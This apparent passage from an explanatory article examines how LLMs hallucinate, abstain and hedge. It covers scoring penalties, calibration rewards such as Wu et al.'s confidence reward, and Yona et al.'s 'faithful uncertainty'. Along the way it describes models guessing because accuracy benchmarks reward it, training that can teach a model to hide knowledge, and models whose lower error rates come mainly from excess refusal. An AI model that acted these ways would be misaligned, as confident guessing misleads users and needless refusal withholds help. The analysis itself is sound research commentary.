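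Kalai and colleagues propose "open rubrics", in which the prompt states how the test scores errors and abstentions. With an open rubric, the check improved every model's score at all four penalties they tried, including zero. At zero, the check could still help because it picked the better of two answers instead of abstaining.

The check also improved scores under a penalty that the models didn't know about. With one point off for each error, Gemini 3 Pro's score rose from 43 to 52 with the check, so the penalty alone was enough to reverse the incentive. Stating the penalty lets a model adapt to it. Grok 4's net score without the check rose from 2 to 22 when the prompt explained the scoring. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 37% to 46% when the prompt said that only correct answers would count. But the models adapted only partly. When each error lost them 3 or 9 points, all four had negative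 scores without the check, so they would have done better by refusing every question.

### Objections to the theory

According to the preprint from OpenAI, hallucination is inevitable only for models that match the distribution of their training text. Some researchers argue that it is inevitable in general, but a program with a database of answers and a calculator could avoid it by answering the questions it covers and saying "I don't know" to everything else. Such a program would be far less useful than a language model. It is harder to build a model that abstains correctly while still answering a wide range of questions.

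Some questions have no available answer, such as the birthday of someone who has never published it. Kalai and colleagues make this point in reply to another objection, that better models with web search will eventually know nearly everything and have little left to guess about. When a search finds nothing, a model still gets a higher accuracy score on average by guessing than by saying it doesn't know.

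They concede that open rubrics are unlike ordinary use, since people rarely tell a chatbot how confident it should be. A model could learn to follow stated penalties in tests and still guess freely when none are stated. Testing each model with and without stated penalties would be sensible.

The theory's weakest claim is that benchmarks are why hallucination persists. The SimpleQA experiment shows that one safeguard lowers accuracy, but not that developers have rejected safeguards for that reason. GPT-5-mini already abstained on more than half of SimpleQA in 2025, and Gemini 4 Argon now has a hallucination rate of 4%. Accuracy leaderboards evidently didn't prevent either result, though they may have slowed progress elsewhere.

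Leaderboards have also begun to change. Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index gives 10% of its weight to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to the share of failures that aren't wrong answers. This creates a threshold for answering that, oddly, depends on the model's other answers. For Gemini 4 Carbon, answering one more question would raise the index on average only if the answer had more than about a 59% chance of being right. For Claude Fable 5.1, replacing an abstention with a certainly correct answer would barely change the index. Its accuracy would rise, but so would its hallucination rate, because the same number of errors would be spread over fewer failures. A fixed penalty for each wrong answer would remove this dependence on other answers.

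### What it costs to remove an error

Raising a model's answering threshold removes correct answers as well as errors. If a calibrated model skips the questions where its confidence is *c*, it loses *c*/(1 − *c*) correct answers for each wrong one it avoids. The table applies this to the earlier calibrated model, which answers 54 right and 46 wrong when it attempts all 100 questions.

| Change in threshold | Confidence of dropped questions | Wrong avoided | Correct lost | Correct lost per wrong avoided |
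|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.4 | 0.1 | 27 | 3 | 0.11 |
| 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.5 | 15 | 15 | 1 |
| 0.8 to 0.95 | 0.9 | 4 | 36 | 9 |

The first few errors are much easier to remove than the last few. A report that training "removed 27 errors" isn't impressive by itself, because the model could have done the same without that training by declining to answer the questions it was least confident about.

With better discrimination, a model gives up fewer correct answers for each error it avoids. Suppose training taught this model to split its 30 middling questions into 15 with a confidence of 0.9 and 15 with a confidence of 0.1. It would still get 54 right if it had to answer everything. But with a threshold of 0.5, it would now give up 4.5 correct answers to avoid 40.5 errors, on average. The original model gave up 18 correct answers to avoid 42 errors.

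Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, argue that current models don't distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones well enough to abstain without losing many correct answers. They simulated a well-calibrated model that gets 75% of questions right and calculated how many correct answers it would lose by abstaining enough to cut its error rate from 25% to 5%. The table converts their results to answers per 100 questions, taking the error rate as a share of all questions, which fits their figures best. The first row shows the result of abstaining at random.

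| AUROC | Wrong avoided | Correct lost | Correct lost per wrong avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 20 | 60 | 3 |
| 0.71 | 20 | 39 | about 2 |
| 0.85 | 20 | about 21 | about 1 |
| 0.95 or more | 20 | fewer than 4 | less than 0.2 |

One paper reviewed earlier studies and found that AUROC on realistic factual questions was usually between 0.70 and 0.85. The paper concludes that most progress on factual questions has come from teaching models more facts, and conjectures that teaching models to recognise what they don't know is inherently difficult.

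The conjecture may be too pessimistic. Yona and colleagues plotted models' results on SimpleQA Verified and found none that combined high accuracy with few errors. Gemini 4 Carbon now comes closer to that combination on AA-Omniscience, but this is a different test, and Carbon's score doesn't show how many correct answers it withheld. Measuring its accuracy when it is told to guess would help settle this. If accuracy rose only slightly, Carbon must be good at recognising which questions it would get wrong.

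### Training a model to state its confidence

*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports results suggesting that training can improve discrimination. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers, and training strengthens whatever earns a high reward. The usual reward, like an accuracy benchmark, depends only on whether the answer is right, so it encourages guessing.

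Their first attempt used the penalty rule directly. They put a randomly chosen threshold in each prompt, and rewarded correct answers and penalised wrong ones accordingly. It didn't work. The model abstained about equally often whatever the threshold, and declined too many questions even at a threshold of zero.

They then asked the model to give an answer with its confidence *p* and left the threshold out of the prompt. For any threshold *t*, the model counts as answering if *p* is at least *t*. It then earns 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and it earns 2*t* − 1 for abstaining. Averaging this reward over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives

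R = 2*pv* − *p*²,

where *v* is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong.

If the answer's true chance of being correct is *q* and the model reports a confidence of *p*, the expected reward is 2*pq* − *p*², which is highest when *p* equals *q*. For example, a model with a 30% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.09 if it reports 30% and −0.27 if it reports 90%. Honest confidence therefore gets the highest expected reward, which isn't true of Burns' score. Being right more often also raises the expected reward, because it equals *q*² for an honest report.

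Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small 4-billion-parameter model, on about 17,000 mathematics problems. They tested it on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard mathematics problems, and on SimpleQA, although the training included no factual questions. They measured calibration error with a smoothed version of ECE.

| Model | BeyondAIME: accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error | SimpleQA: accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error |
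|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 29.1% | 0.72 | 0.63 | 6.2% | 0.56 | 0.82 |
| Trained with the usual reward | 36.1% | 0.79 | 0.56 | – | – | – |
| Trained with the confidence reward | 39.5% | 0.90 | 0.18 | 5.8% | 0.70 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.4% | 0.70 | 0.43 | 54.5% | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| Grok 4 | – | – | – | 49.2% | 0.66 | 0.31 |
| GPT-5 | 68.0% | 0.71 | 0.16 | 43.8% | 0.84 | 0.10 |

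On mathematics, the new reward greatly improved discrimination with no sign of lower accuracy. The fair comparison is with the model trained on the usual reward, since that training also improved both measures somewhat. With 100 problems, the small difference in accuracy between the two trained models could be due to chance.

The improvement in discrimination carried over to factual questions, where AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.70. The published figures imply that a user who accepts only answers with a stated confidence of at least 50% would have received 80 to 86 wrong answers per 100 SimpleQA questions before training and 40 to 46 after it. The model is right only about 6% of the time, so the user would have lost at most about 6 correct answers per 100 questions. The reduction in wrong answers is large, but the model is still badly overconfident because it gives more than 40 wrong answers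 at that threshold.

The small model's calibration error on SimpleQA was about the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Wu and colleagues also describe it as on a par with Grok 4's, but Grok's error was a third lower, and GPT-5's was less than a quarter as large. Gemini's calibration was poor, so matching it isn't much of an achievement. A model that reported 6% confidence on every question would have a lower calibration error than all of these models, so the rise in AUROC is better evidence that the training worked.

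They also tried reading confidence from the critic, a network that predicts rewards during training. This method had the lowest calibration error on BeyondAIME (0.06) but did worse than stated confidence on SimpleQA (0.67), so the best method on tasks like those used in training may not be the best on other tasks.

#### Confidence in separate steps

For longer answers, Wu and colleagues had the model state its confidence in each step of a solution. During training they had labels only for the final answer, so they had to combine the step confidences into one. Multiplying them allowed the model to stay overconfident about each step. For example, ten steps at 80% give a product of 11%, which may be about right for the whole solution even if several steps are plainly wrong. Using the lowest step confidence instead trained the model to identify its weakest step.

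The second method worked better for judging steps. AUROC for individual steps rose from 0.62 before training to 0.79 after, compared with 0.74 for multiplication and 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5 graded the steps with access to the correct final answer, but the researchers don't report checking its grades against people's.

In all of these tests, the researchers prompted the model for a confidence level and applied the threshold afterwards. The study therefore doesn't show whether the model would abstain or hedge more in ordinary conversation.

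### Training that may encourage guessing

Training on reasoning may make models more willing to guess. Yona and colleagues cite several studies in which extended reasoning increased hallucination, and another, AbstentionBench, in which it made models worse at abstaining. They suggest that training rewards models for ending their reasoning with an answer, so models learn to find reasons to give one.

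The HalluHard results on reasoning were mixed. They came from turning reasoning on and off, which shows what a finished model does with more time, but measuring the effect of training requires comparing the same model before and after training. Wu and colleagues' usual-reward model comes close to such a comparison, and its discrimination and calibration both improved on BeyondAIME. But every problem there had an answer, so the result doesn't show whether training made the model more likely to answer impossible ones. A better test would include problems with a necessary detail removed.

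The effect of fine-tuning on new facts can also change during training. OpenAI's preprint cites experiments in which such fine-tuning first lowered the hallucination rate and later raised it. A researcher who tested only once, early in training, could conclude that fine-tuning helped. It would be safer to test at several points, on facts from the new material and on unrelated ones.

Training a model on examples of "I don't know" has a similar problem, which Yona and colleagues call the bootstrapping paradox. The examples are fixed, but knowledge differs between models and changes during training. If the answer in an example is "I don't know" but the model has learned the fact, the example teaches the model to hide knowledge. If the answer is a fact the model hasn't learned, the example may teach it to make unsupported claims. Developers can reduce the problem by testing the model's knowledge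 just before they create the examples and by updating the examples during training.

### Checking an intervention

Yona and colleagues argue that many models said to hallucinate less simply refuse more often. They recommend plotting the full curve of errors against correct answers retained, and showing that the new model retains more correct answers at the same error rate. A tester can compare the model on three measures before and after training.

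| What training changed | Accuracy when told to guess | Error rate at equal coverage | Abstentions under the ordinary prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold only | Same | Same | More or fewer |
| Discrimination | Same | Lower | May not change |
| Knowledge | Higher | Usually lower | Usually fewer |
| Damage to existing knowledge | Lower | Usually higher | May go either way |

Several of these changes can occur together. For example, a model may learn new facts but also become more willing to guess, so the number of wrong answers might stay the same.

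A single score can't separate these cases, even with a suitable penalty. Kalai and colleagues' consistency check raised GPT-5's net score from 18 to 30 when the prompt stated a one-point penalty. Comparing two answers may have given the model new information about which ones were unreliable. But GPT-5 may also have answered too readily without the check, and if so, a higher threshold for answering would have recovered some of the gain by itself. Plotting the curve for single answers would show how much. The comparison should also account for the check using three model calls instead of one.

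The tester should also check whether the improvement comes from a superficial rule. For example, a model might learn to abstain or hedge whenever a name looks rare, regardless of whether it can answer correctly. The earlier test with famous and obscure people would reveal this, because such a model would decline to answer questions about obscure people that it could answer correctly, and guess at questions about famous people that it couldn't.

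Finally, training can make a model worse at things the test doesn't measure. Yona and colleagues warn that a model trained to refuse obscure questions may become evasive about common knowledge, or less helpful with reasoning, programming and creative writing. The developer should test these too, using the same prompts before and after training. This kind of comparison revealed a problem with Wu and colleagues' first method, which made their model decline questions at a threshold of zero.

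### Hedging instead of abstaining

If abstaining makes a model withhold too many correct answers, it could instead give uncertain answers and label them as uncertain. Yona and colleagues argue for this approach, which they call faithful uncertainty. They define a hallucination as a confident error, so a wrong answer with a suitable hedge doesn't count as one. This is close to the definition used here, because a model that offers a guess as a guess isn't asserting it as fact.

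A hedge is faithful if it matches how likely the model is to give a conflicting answer when asked again. When DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Kalai's birthday, a faithful reply would have presented each as little more than a guess. If the model would give the same answer every time, it should state it firmly, even if the answer turns out to be wrong. Yona and colleagues call these consistent wrong answers honest mistakes and leave them to be fixed by improving the model's knowledge.

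They argue that hedging according to the model's uncertainty is easier than eliminating errors, because it requires access only to that uncertainty and not to the truth. Hedging also keeps useful information. If a model is well calibrated and 60% confident in each of 100 answers, refusing to give them would lose about 60 correct answers. Hedging keeps those answers and warns the user that each of the 100 may be wrong.

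They also want models with tools to use this uncertainty. A model can search when its uncertainty is high and save time by skipping the search when it is low. It can also give less weight to a search result that conflicts with an answer it has high confidence in.

Yona and colleagues discuss three objections to the proposal. The first is that users like decisive answers and may see constant hedging as incompetence. They reply that a model can mark just the doubtful date or line of code, and that the proposal doesn't apply to creative writing. The second is that working on uncertainty will distract from making models more knowledgeable. They reply that models need both. The third is that models may contain better information about truth than anyone has yet extracted, so researchers should keep trying to improve discrimination. Yona and colleagues support that work but doubt that such information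 exists for every obscure fact.

The third objection seems stronger than they allow. Wu and colleagues raised AUROC considerably with a fairly simple reward, so a small model had at least some room to improve. It is too early to treat discrimination as a fixed limit.

A more basic problem is that hedging leaves the trade-off to the user. Yona and colleagues say hedging removes it, but someone who receives 100 answers marked "60% sure" still has to act on all of them, ignore them all or check them. Hedging is an improvement for a user who can check, and it lets different users apply different thresholds. It helps much less when a program acts on the answer and discards the hedge.

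A hedge that is faithful to the model's own uncertainty also isn't necessarily useful. A model that gives the same false answer every time would be faithful if it stated that answer confidently. Users also need the stated uncertainty to reflect how likely the answer is to be correct, which again depends on calibration and discrimination.

Current models are far from this. In *Wrong with Confidence*, hedging was a poor guide to whether an answer was right. Standard grading largely ignores hedges, so developers have little reason to improve them. A test of faithful uncertainty would have to record how sure each answer sounds, sample the same question repeatedly to see how often the answers conflict, and compare the two. It should also report the share of correct answers at each level of expressed certainty, because a model that is consistently wrong could otherwise do well. When confidence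 is very low, abstaining may still be better, since few people asking for a birthday would benefit from a date with a 1 in 365 chance of being right.
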